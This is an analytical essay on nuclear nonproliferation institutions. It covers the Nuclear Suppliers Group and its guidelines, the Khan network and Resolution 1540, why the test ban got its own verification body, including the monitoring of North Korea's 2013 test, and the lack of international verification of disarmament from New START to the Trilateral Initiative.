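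A committee of the 1990 review conference had recommended full-scope safeguards too. The suppliers took up the recommendation even though the conference ended without a final declaration. In its own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG gives the committee much of the credit for the group's revival. Stewart thinks Iraq was the main cause. That seems likelier, because governments had heard calls for full-scope safeguards for fifteen years without acting together.

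The guidelines, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254, have two parts. Part 1 covers goods especially designed for nuclear use and the technology behind them, such as reactor designs. Article III.2 of the NPT does not mention this technology. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants these goods needs full-scope safeguards, physical protection and a formal promise of peaceful use, and it must impose the same terms on any re-export. Since 1994 an exporting government must also be satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation, because Iraq had shown that an NPT party could cheat.

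Part 2 covers dual-use goods, including certain valves, pumps and lasers. The licensing officer judges the buyer by whether the order fits the declared purpose, whether the firm has a history of secret purchasing, and whether its country controls its own exports. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's answers to common questions, members considering a new dual-use item ask whether "proliferators actually sought these items" and whether controls on it are feasible. This keeps the list short enough for customs officers to use, but it also means that items tend to be added only after a proliferator has sought them.

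Each member licenses its own exports, as states do for advanced AI chips, and the group makes no joint decisions on sales. To stop a buyer from trying one exporter after another, a member that refuses to export a dual-use item notifies the others. Any member that then receives the same request must consult the one that refused before approving the sale, but may still approve it. Members adopt and change the guidelines by consensus. The group has no inspectors to check that members apply them and no penalties for members that don't.

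The 1992 condition ties the group to the IAEA. Suppliers do not need their own inspectors, because they can make a sale depend on the buyer's agreement with the Agency. In 2005 the members also agreed on a procedure for suspending transfers, through national decisions, to countries that break their safeguards agreements. A finding by the IAEA's Board can therefore lead suppliers to cut a state off, even if the Security Council does nothing. But each supplier decides for itself, which weakens the procedure. Russia voted against referring Iran in September 2026, and the other members cannot make it stop fuelling the reactor it built at Bushehr.

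Less passes from the group to the IAEA. The IAEA used the group's trigger list to draw up the list of equipment exports that states report under the Additional Protocol. But it has long wanted the group's denial notices too, since a refused order for special steel may be an early sign of a secret plant. Some members fear that sharing the notices would expose commercial secrets, and the group has never agreed to do so, as Louis Reitmann explains in his Vienna Center brief on the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

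### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan's agents then bought components across Europe instead of ordering a complete plant, and most of those components were not on any control list. In 1978 a British factory legally shipped the agents frequency inverters, which control the speed of a centrifuge's motor.

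The British government had known since 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods. Stewart argues that because the NSG had stopped meeting, Britain had no forum where it could raise this, and arranging controls case by case took several years. His explanation of the delay is persuasive, but it is less clear that faster controls would have stopped Pakistan, which was willing to pay well over the market price and to make what it could not buy.

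From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The NSG adopted its dual-use list in 1992, while this trade was under way, but the network evaded it. Trading companies in Dubai placed orders and hid the real customer. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and its owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Malaysia belonged to the group. Workshops in Turkey, which had joined in 2000, also supplied the network, so membership alone did not prevent the trade. Intelligence services exposed the Libyan deal, and in October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials diverted a ship carrying the Malaysian parts to an Italian port. Khan confessed on television the following February.

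The NSG responded in 2004 with a "catch-all" rule that members should require a licence even for unlisted goods if these are, or may be, for a nuclear explosive programme. The rule works only when somebody knows or suspects the goods' purpose, which Khan's intermediaries specialised in hiding.

The Security Council tried to reach the countries outside the club. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, and to control exports, transit and re-export of the materials for making them. Pakistan, then a temporary member of the Council, voted for it. The Council used its power to bind all states, so Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates acquired a legal duty they had never negotiated. Some governments objected that fifteen states were in effect making law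 for the rest, and that the five with vetoes were exempting their own arsenals.

The resolution contains no list of controlled goods and no penalty for ignoring it. A committee collects national reports and offers help, but it cannot inspect. Many governments have met the duty by copying the NSG's lists into their own law, often from the European Union's export regulation, which combines the lists of several clubs. Reitmann points out that some of the world's largest shipping hubs are now model enforcers without belonging to any of these groups. The NSG's rules have no legal force, and the Council's legal duty has little detail. A state that takes both seriously ends up with a working system, but one that does not will probably face nothing worse than a request for a report.

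### The exemption for India and the reactors for Pakistan

The requirement for full-scope safeguards excluded India because it would not give up its weapons or open its military plants to inspection. In July 2005 the United States agreed with India to restore civil nuclear trade, and it then had to persuade every other supplier. The NSG adopted an exemption in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and some others held out for tighter terms. In return, India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, open the civil ones to the IAEA, accept an additional protocol, follow the NSG's guidelines and maintain its testing moratorium.

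Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and they do, because India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Opponents replied that India's reactors had been short of uranium, so each tonne of imported fuel would free a tonne of Indian uranium for bombs. If India tests again, the exemption provides only for members to meet, with no automatic penalty. Both sides have a point about the reactors, but the exemption did more damage to the 1992 condition itself. That condition had been valuable to suppliers because it applied to everybody, and the group waived it for a large market with a powerful sponsor.

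China avoided the condition without asking for an exemption. The 1992 rule does not apply to contracts made before April of that year or, for countries that joined later, before they joined. When China joined in 2004, it claimed this "grandfather" clause for reactor sales to Pakistan, which also rejects full-scope safeguards. Other members objected that the document China relied on was not a supply agreement. China still built two more reactors at Chashma, then two much larger ones near Karachi, and began another at Chashma at the end of 2024.

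Russia had done something similar. Between the late 1990s and 2007 it justified sales of fuel and equipment to India partly by an old cooperation agreement and partly by an exception for reactor safety. Other members disputed both claims. In a group that decides by consensus, a member accused of breaking the rules can block any ruling against itself.

The IAEA inspects the Chinese reactors in Pakistan and the imported fuel in India. But neither country had to accept inspection of the rest of its nuclear program, the condition that suppliers had spent seventeen years trying to agree on.

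### Is it a cartel?

Many developing countries have complained that the suppliers' guidelines deny them technology that Article IV of the NPT promises. They took no part in writing the guidelines, the meetings are confidential, and the members include most of the countries that already have enrichment plants. NPT review conferences have raised the complaint in milder terms. The final document of the 2000 conference asked suppliers to be open about their arrangements and to ensure that they do not hamper peaceful nuclear energy.

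The suppliers reply that the group sets no prices and cannot limit supply. Members must accept the same conditions when they buy, and most of them are importers. The suppliers add that nearly all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Reitmann supports them with two UN reviews from 2022, neither of which contained evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. He also cites European Union figures for that year showing that controls covered 2% of all exports and officials refused 0.04%, about one in fifty of those controlled.

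These figures cover every kind of export control, so they are weak evidence about nuclear trade. They also leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Outsiders cannot check the claim about who gets refused, because the notices are secret. Still, critics have not produced a list of NPT parties in good standing that the guidelines kept from buying a power reactor.

The objection has more force for enrichment and reprocessing. Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011), a buyer of this technology must, among other things, be an NPT party with no safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's Board, follow the NSG's guidelines, and have reported to the Security Council that it controls its exports under Resolution 1540. A state can meet every condition and still be refused, because suppliers have promised one another restraint. The suppliers'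 legal position is fairly strong, since Article IV of the NPT obliges parties to share technology in general terms and does not oblige anyone to sell a centrifuge plant. Politically, their restraint looks like a second division between haves and have-nots, on top of the one in the treaty.

### Who may join

The NSG admits new members by consensus, and nobody has joined since Serbia in 2013. India and Pakistan both applied in 2016. The group lists membership of the NPT or a similar treaty among the "factors" to consider, so India's supporters argue that it is not a strict requirement. They also say that a growing nuclear exporter should be inside the system. Opponents answer that India already follows the guidelines, that a larger group would find consensus harder, and that admitting a nuclear-armed state from outside the NPT would contradict the group's purpose. China has insisted on one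 rule for all such states, which in practice links India's case to Pakistan's. The Khan affair has hurt Pakistan's bid. Whichever of the two countries joined first could veto the other.

The group still routinely reviews and updates its controls. At its fiftieth-anniversary plenary in Cape Town in 2025, members tightened and updated technical entries such as the one for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand. The IAEA published the consolidated lists in April 2026, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's slides. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered for the Argentine chair at the review conference in May, reports that a five-year review of enrichment technology found no need to change the rules on it.

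Information sharing is in worse shape. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine all belong to the group, and members have become reluctant to give sensitive intelligence to governments they regard as rivals. Reitmann warns that without regular denial notices, licensing officers will apply the guidelines inconsistently, and a buyer refused in one country can again try the next.

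## Why did the test ban get its own verification organisation?

Exporting governments never asked the IAEA to run their controls, but the diplomats who negotiated the test ban in Geneva had a detailed offer from the Agency to verify it for two years. They let the offer lapse in February 1996, and the treaty they finished that summer provided for a new organisation. Its preparatory staff now work in the same Vienna complex as the IAEA.

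### Auditing material and listening for explosions

IAEA inspectors start from what a state has declared, but a state testing a nuclear weapon in secret would not declare the test. Test ban monitors therefore have to watch the whole planet, including the oceans and countries that haven't signed the treaty, and distinguish a nuclear explosion from earthquakes, mine blasts and storms.

Verifying a test ban requires much less cooperation from the suspected country than checking its plutonium stores does. A large underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments thousands of kilometres away can record, so a station in Kazakhstan can detect a blast in western China without China's help. But test ban inspectors have to work quickly. Stored plutonium can be recounted for decades, while the aftershocks that help to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake die away within weeks,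 and half of any xenon-133, a radioactive gas from fission, decays about every five days.

A test ban also mainly affects different countries from those the IAEA mainly inspects. According to the United Nations' *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994), the five nuclear-weapon states had by then conducted some 2,000 test explosions, 1,051 of them American and 715 Soviet, and India had conducted one. In those five states, the IAEA inspects only the civil plants that their governments choose to offer.

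Arguments over verification had held up a test ban since the 1950s. In the early 1960s the nuclear powers could not agree whether foreign inspectors should make three visits a year or seven, so their 1963 treaty left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each power could monitor for itself. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their earthquake records. The group ran trial exchanges in 1984 and 1991. By August 1995 a third trial linked 37 main stations and 75 auxiliary ones to a data centre in Virginia, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report on the talks by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Seismologists were therefore already running a rough version of the network outside the IAEA before anyone had to choose an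 organisation.

### The IAEA's offer

Sweden's 1991 draft had envisaged a new organisation to verify the ban, but in 1993 Sweden proposed that the IAEA do it. The conference invited the Agency to explain what it could do. Mohamed ElBaradei, an IAEA official who later became its director general, presented the first of four papers in February 1994.

The main advantages of using the IAEA were cost and speed, which the verification specialist Patricia Lewis weighed in a chapter of Arnett's *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The IAEA already had a building, an administration, laboratories, and inspectors who had gone to Iraq in teams of up to 30. A new body would first have to find offices, and a dispute over leases had just slowed the creation of the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague.

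In its last paper, in December 1995, the IAEA argued that safeguards and test-ban verification also belonged together. Its inspectors were already checking that non-nuclear-weapon states put no material into explosive devices, and therefore none into tests. The Agency hoped to run test-ban verification as a department with its own budget and some autonomy, and it estimated overheads at 13 to 22%, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

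The savings were less certain than they looked. Lewis pointed out that the IAEA had little office space to spare and that seismic records alone might come to 100 pages a day, so the Agency might have had to negotiate leases after all. The Agency said that the stations and the data centre would need separate funding whichever organisation ran them. It also admitted that it had no particular expertise in monitoring underwater sound or low-frequency sound in the air.

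Critics of using the IAEA, Lewis reported, also pointed out that it had little experience of seismology and none on the scale required. They thought the Agency was struggling to adjust to the end of the cold war and that a new organisation would be healthier. Lewis added that the IAEA's Board would include some countries outside the test ban and leave out most of those inside it. This objection is weaker because, as she noted, the Board had long overseen NPT inspections with the same mismatch. The shortage of seismologists was a real weakness, but a new organisation would have had to recruit them as well.

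Australia suggested a small separate organisation in Vienna that would hire the IAEA for conference services and some technical work. Lewis found that support was moving towards this proposal by July 1994. The negotiating text of September 1995, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995), still had one paragraph entrusting verification to the IAEA and another letting the new organisation delegate tasks to the IAEA. Both were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. According to a footnote, some delegations were considering "an entirely independent Organization". By October only Brazil and Egypt still backed Sweden.

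The United States and China had strongly opposed the Swedish proposal, while most governments saw good arguments on both sides. Early in 1996 the American delegation appeared ready to change its mind and accept an autonomous department inside the IAEA. Too few other delegations would do the same, and Sweden and Egypt withdrew the proposal in February.

### Stated reasons and guesses

The records contain plenty of argument about cost and competence, but they leave out the reasons of the two governments that mattered most. The Acronym Institute's 1996 report notes American and Chinese opposition without explaining it. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), the fullest later history, says only that a consensus emerged for an independent organisation. Rebecca Johnson also reported on the talks from Geneva for the Acronym Institute, so the agreement between the two accounts adds little evidence.

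Several guesses fit the facts. The nuclear-weapon states may have preferred a governing council they could help design to the IAEA's existing Board. The IAEA had also recently missed Iraq's secret programme, which probably hurt its standing in Washington. India, whose signature the negotiators wanted, objected to any mention of the NPT in the text and may have found a body with no NPT duties easier to accept. But India had been on the IAEA's Board for decades, which weakens this last explanation.

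The best explanation is probably that delegations reused what they had. The same conference had just written the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own organisation. Australia's draft borrowed heavily from that convention, and Lewis expected any new test-ban body to look very much like the chemical one. The late American change of mind may have been about money, since the US delegation was also trying to reduce its cash payments by offering stations and services instead, but that too is a guess.

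### Who would sit on the Council

Governments fought harder over the new organisation's Executive Council, which would decide on inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states, Japan and Germany all wanted assured seats, and at one point Japan proposed having no council.

One plan in the September 1995 text would have seated every member of the IAEA Board that joined the test ban, and let the parties elect others to bring the total to 41 or 65. A rival plan reserved places for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading ones in each region, much as the IAEA does.

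States without a nuclear industry disliked both. The Acronym Institute reported in 1995 that they thought the rule would discriminate against developing countries and discourage governments from giving up nuclear power, since doing so might lose them influence. Some said it would put foxes in charge of the henhouse. They conceded that they had fewer experts, but thought that having rejected both nuclear power and nuclear weapons made them better judges of a test ban.

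One side made a sound point about incentives. Owning reactors is little evidence that a country can judge a seismic record, and a country without any can be skilled at monitoring. The other side's best argument was that the states most likely to be inspected would not join a body that might exclude them.

The final treaty shares 51 seats among six regions: ten each for Africa and for North America and western Europe, nine for Latin America, eight for south-east Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, and seven each for eastern Europe and for the Middle East and South Asia. In every region, one seat rotates alphabetically, and at least a third of the seats go to states with strong claims under criteria that include relevant nuclear capabilities, monitoring stations, expertise and contributions to the budget. The region fills the rest by election or rotation. A country can build a claim by hosting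 stations, and the nuclear-weapon states can expect to sit almost continuously, although their seats are not formally permanent. Some grievances over the regional grouping remained, because Arab governments did not want Israel counted in their region and Israel feared that its neighbours would never elect it.

### Four kinds of sensor

The International Monitoring System uses four technologies, since no single one works underground, under water and in the air.

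| Technology | Stations planned | What the sensors record | What else can set them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves through the ground | Earthquakes, mine blasts |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Undersea volcanoes, air guns on survey ships |
| Infrasound | 60 | Air-pressure waves too low to hear | Meteors, storms, rocket launches |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 are also to measure xenon | Radioactive dust and gas | Reactors, factories making medical isotopes |

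The primary seismic stations send data continuously, and the data centre requests data from the auxiliary ones when it needs to locate an event more precisely. Eleven ocean stations are enough because sound travels thousands of kilometres through a layer of deep water. Seismic, ocean and infrasound stations can show that something exploded, and where, but only the radionuclide stations can show that it was nuclear. They depend on gas leaking from the test site and on the wind carrying it to them.

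Bargaining over money and politics, as well as physics, shaped the mix of sensors. Russia wanted only 20 fixed radionuclide sensors, with three aircraft in reserve, while most other countries wanted 75 or 100. China, backed by Pakistan, asked for satellites, and for sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion in the air. Other delegations thought infrasound would cover most of that need, and suspected China mainly wanted to keep out other countries' satellite intelligence.

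Delegations also disagreed about who should interpret the data. The United States wanted the International Data Centre to process and distribute records but leave the conclusions to governments. A few states wanted to hear only about suspicious events. Many poorer countries had no seismologists and feared being shut out of decisions if they received only raw data. Lewis had warned of such a two-tier system, in which technically advanced states could rely on their own sources and would see little reason to pay for shared analysis.

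Under the compromise, the centre's analysts locate each event, estimate its size and screen out those that look natural. They also help any government that asks. They do not announce that a country has carried out a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the states. This protects the staff from political pressure, but it also allows two governments to draw opposite conclusions from the same bulletin.

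### A North Korean test, from signal to report

On 12 February 2013, just before 03:00 GMT, North Korea set off a nuclear device inside a mountain at Punggye-ri. The shock reached stations in neighbouring countries within a few minutes and the far side of the Earth in about twenty. Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the explosion.

Computers in Vienna compared the arrival times to work out where and when the waves had started. The CTBTO's signatories received a first estimate a little over an hour after the explosion, before North Korea had announced it. Analysts then checked the signals by hand. They put the magnitude at 4.9 and located the source to within about eight kilometres, close to the sites of North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests. The shallow source and sharp first pulse suggested an explosion.

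The centre does not publish explosive yields, so governments made their own estimates. South Korea's defence ministry suggested six to seven kilotons, and Germany's federal geological institute at first said about 40. The estimates differed so much partly because converting magnitude to yield depends on the rock and the depth of the device, which outsiders did not know.

Evidence that the explosion was nuclear took eight weeks to appear. In early April a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected two forms of radioactive xenon. Xenon-133 has a half-life of a little over five days, and xenon-131m one of about twelve. After 55 days, decay alone leaves roughly one part in 1,400 of the xenon-133 and one part in 25 of the xenon-131m, so the ratio between them shows roughly how long ago they formed. The measured ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier.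 A reactor could in principle have released the gas, but the timing matched the explosion, and wind models showed that the gas could have come from the test site.

The UN Security Council had already tightened sanctions on 7 March, a month before the gas reached Takasaki, because North Korea had boasted of the test. The monitoring would have mattered much more if North Korea had denied the test. The network had also improved a good deal since the much weaker test of October 2006. Tibor Tóth, then the organisation's head, wrote in a comment for Johnson's book that 20 stations detected the 2006 test when only 60% of the system existed.

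### How an inspection would start

If the treaty were in force, any party could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, supporting the request with the network's data or its own intelligence. China and Pakistan opposed the use of intelligence, saying that false American reports had harmed them in the past. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, made its use a condition of signing. The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, settled on wording that allows information from national sources if it is consistent with international law. Delegates understood this wording to exclude spying.

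The accused state would have three days to explain itself, and the Council would vote within four days of the request. Inspectors would arrive within a week of the request and could stay for 60 days, or up to 70 more if the Council agreed. They would fly over the area, listen for aftershocks and sample gas from the soil. They could drill only after another vote. The state could shield sensitive buildings unrelated to the suspected test.

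The treaty nearly failed over how many votes should be needed to approve an inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority, 26 of the 51 members. China feared that the United States and its allies could always get that many, and asked for two thirds, or 34. Britain, France and Russia leaned towards China's fallback of three fifths, and the United States gave way in the summer of 1996. The treaty requires "at least 30 affirmative votes" for an inspection.

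An on-site inspection needs 30 votes from the 51 members of the test-ban Council, or 59%. This is a demanding rule, because an abstention counts the same as a vote against. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board referred Syria to the Security Council with 17 votes from 35 members, or 49%, and a similar split on the test-ban Council would have stopped an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the council vote to block it.

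### The 44 states

No inspection has ever taken place, because the treaty has never entered into force. Britain, China and Russia insisted that it bind India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five nuclear-weapon states, and Pakistan and Egypt agreed. The drafters required that, before the treaty could take effect, it be ratified by all 44 members of the Geneva conference that appeared in the IAEA's published tables of power and research reactors, rather than naming the eight states directly.

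Australia and Iran had each drafted a less rigid treaty, with a list of required states and a way to proceed if any one of them held out. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Ramaker offered a four-stage compromise on 20 June 1996, and Britain and Russia rejected it at once. The United States preferred a looser rule but was concentrating on inspections. Also on 20 June, India announced that it would not sign and would accept no text that pressured it to join. India blocked the treaty in Geneva in August, so supporters took it to the General Assembly.

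At the end of 2008, when Johnson's book went to press, 148 states had ratified and nine of the 44 had not. The total has since risen to 178, but the number missing from the 44 is still nine, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

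Giving the job to the IAEA would not have avoided this problem. The condition for entry into force is part of the treaty, and Britain, China and Russia would presumably have demanded it whoever did the monitoring. An IAEA department might have been more secure than a commission set up to prepare for the treaty's entry into force, but it too would have needed a country's consent to enter its test site.

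A ban on underground tests might have been easier to bring into force as an amendment to the 1963 test ban treaty, whose parties met in January 1991 to consider one. An amendment binds every party once a majority that includes the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union has ratified it. India, Israel and Pakistan were all parties, so they would have been bound without any further decision of their own. The United States and Britain opposed the amendment, arguing that verification needed a proper negotiation, and each could veto it. France and China had not joined the 1963 treaty, so the amendment would not have bound them. All five nuclear-weapon states signed the separate treaty, but any one of 44 governments can keep it from entering into force by not ratifying it.

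In the meantime the commission can build stations and send out data, but no country is legally required to keep its stations running. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and released radiation. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. When asked, Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary.

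### Testing disputes since 2023

President Vladimir Putin presented Russia's 2023 withdrawal of its ratification as matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep hosting its monitoring stations.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department would carry out any tests, said the plan involved no nuclear explosions. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, then told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

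Part of the dispute is about very small explosions. During the negotiations, the nuclear-weapon states considered allowing tests below some limit, and their preferences ranged from 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent for the United States to as much as 300 tons for France. In August 1995 France and the United States gave up any threshold, and the others later accepted a complete ban. But the negotiators had designed the seismic network to detect explosions of about one kiloton with high confidence. In practice it can detect explosions down to around 500 tons, so it may still miss a wide range of banned explosions. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of testing in that range, which Russia denies.

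In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Geneva conference that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests, which involves setting off the device in a large cavity so that less of the shock reaches the rock. China denied the charge. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day. The organisation later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two events twelve seconds apart, both too small for anyone to identify their cause from those data alone.

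Floyd's statement does not clear China, because the sensors could miss a muffled explosion of that size. The two faint tremors are only weak evidence for the accusation. The negotiators designed inspections for such cases. Arnett explains in his introduction that even the smallest nuclear experiments leave traces of plutonium or uranium that inspectors could recognise, although finding the right spot would be difficult. In the summer of 2020, inspectors could also have looked for short-lived gases in the soil, but these had decayed long before the accusation became public.

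The United States and China, the accuser and the accused, also pay much of the organisation's budget. The CTBTO bases its contributions on the UN scale, adjusted for its own membership, and on that scale the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. Their combined share of the 2026 budget of US$139.31 million is nearly $60 million. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for inspection preparations but kept paying for the monitoring network, which shows that a large contributor can stop funding one part of the treaty while still supporting the part it finds useful.

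The data have uses beyond test monitoring, which gives governments another reason to keep the stations running. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the signatories agreed to share seismic and ocean data with tsunami warning centres. Centres around the Pacific were receiving those data when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in July 2025.

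## Why does no international body verify nuclear disarmament?

The CTBTO's stations can detect a country testing a new warhead, but no international body counts the warheads that already exist. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that there were 12,241 in January 2025, 90% of them held by Russia and the United States, as Geo News reported. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Article VI, on disarmament, mentions a later treaty "under strict and effective international control" but doesn't assign that control to any body.

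### Who gained from the omission

The identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the American and Soviet delegations tabled in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in a few lines of the preamble. Sweden and India wanted a test ban and a halt to the production of bomb material as part of the bargain. Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and a weaker version of its text became Article VI.

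The two superpowers gained most from this arrangement, because they kept foreign inspectors out of their weapons plants and accepted no timetable for disarmament. Their allies, who relied on those weapons for protection, also gained. The other parties got a conference every five years where they could raise objections. They might not have got more by insisting, because the nuclear powers had recently failed to agree on even a handful of inspections a year for a test ban.

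The treaty's drafters could have asked the nuclear-weapon states for an inventory of their nuclear material, even if there was nothing to inspect until states agreed on a cut. Every other party has to give the IAEA an inventory before safeguards start. The five never did, so their production histories have become harder to reconstruct. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, 2.8 of about 111 tonnes were missing from the measured stock. Measurement error and waste probably explain most of the difference, but the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350. An outside inspector could hardly do better with the records of a less open government.

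### Inspection by the rival

Washington and Moscow have checked each other's compliance with their nuclear arms agreements without an international body. For the first agreements, in 1972, each relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspectors, who watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles, but it let each side remove and keep the nuclear devices beforehand. No treaty between the two has verified the destruction of a warhead.

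New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Stored warheads and short-range weapons did not count. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the inspections that checked warheads. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, sat on each missile at a base. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened it so they could count the cones. The host could cover the cones as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

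By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023)). The arrangement suited both governments because each had inspectors in the other's bases and therefore something to lose by cheating. The inspectors also came from a country that already knew how to build a warhead, so anything they saw by accident would not have created a new nuclear power. The other members of the NPT had to rely on the totals the two governments chose to publish.

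The checks stopped in stages, well before the treaty did.

| Measure | What it showed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Warheads on a missile that the visitors chose | Both sides paused them in March 2020 for the pandemic; Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| Joint commission | Disputes and technical questions | Russia called off the November 2022 session and agreed to no other |
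| Data exchange, twice a year | Warhead totals, overall and by base | Russia's last figures date from September 2022; the United States stopped sending its own in March 2023 |
| Notifications | Movements of missiles and changes in their status | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States that June |
| Flight-test data | How new missiles performed | Russia stopped exchanging them when it suspended the treaty in 2023 |

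Russia's last declaration listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so a small breach would be very hard to detect. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit through much of 2024 and might at times have slightly exceeded it, but ruled out any large excess with high confidence. National intelligence could therefore detect a large violation but not determine whether a small one had occurred.

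New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification, but Washington never formally answered (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Trump administration wants a wider agreement that covers China and all Russian warheads. China says the United States and Russia must first reduce their larger arsenals. Some older arrangements survive, including advance notice of missile launches (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*).

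On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the US, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Trump had said beforehand that inspections in all three countries would be possible under an agreement on cuts, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations had begun by December.

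An international inspectorate might not have lasted any longer. Russia said it closed its bases to American inspectors because US travel restrictions kept its own inspectors at home. It could not have used that excuse to refuse international inspectors, but it would still have been in dispute with the United States over Ukraine. IAEA inspectors have also lost access in Iran despite a binding agreement.

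### South Africa's six bombs

The IAEA has verified the elimination of a nuclear arsenal once, in South Africa. The country built six simple uranium bombs and had parts for a seventh. It dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, melted down the uranium, and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in July 1991. The government kept the bombs and their dismantling secret until President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993.

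By then the government had also destroyed most of the design documents. The Agency added weapons specialists to its team and worked from the remaining evidence. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's daily operating records with the uranium in store, examined leftover bomb components, and watched workers fill in the test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They found that the uranium stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and saw no sign that any weapon had survived.

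South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, and its case shows that an international body can verify nuclear disarmament when a government wants to be believed. It is a weak model for Russia or the United States, because the inspectors never had to examine a warhead, only metal that no longer had its secret shape. A country that has given up all its bombs also has less to hide than one that intends to keep a thousand.

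### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia and the United States had tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium after the cold war, and in 1996 they began working with the IAEA on a way to put it under permanent inspection. The IAEA's Statute already allowed this, under the clause that had let the agency take over American inspections in the 1960s. The United States had offered ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium for inspection in 1993, but existing arrangements were too loose because it could withdraw the material whenever it liked.

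Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The three parties could have limited the scheme to metal already melted into unclassified form, which would have needed no new system. At the other extreme, inspectors could have followed warheads from the moment they came off a missile. The parties chose to accept classified components without trying to prove that they came from warheads. Proving it would have meant giving the IAEA a reference pattern for each warhead type, and neither government was ready to do that.

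Sealed containers of weapon components would go into a plant that turned the components into ordinary material for reactor fuel. Inspectors would check everything that entered and left, and go inside once a year to make sure no components were piling up. They planned their sampling to detect losses of about 1% of the stock, reasoning that a smaller diversion would not change the strategic balance.

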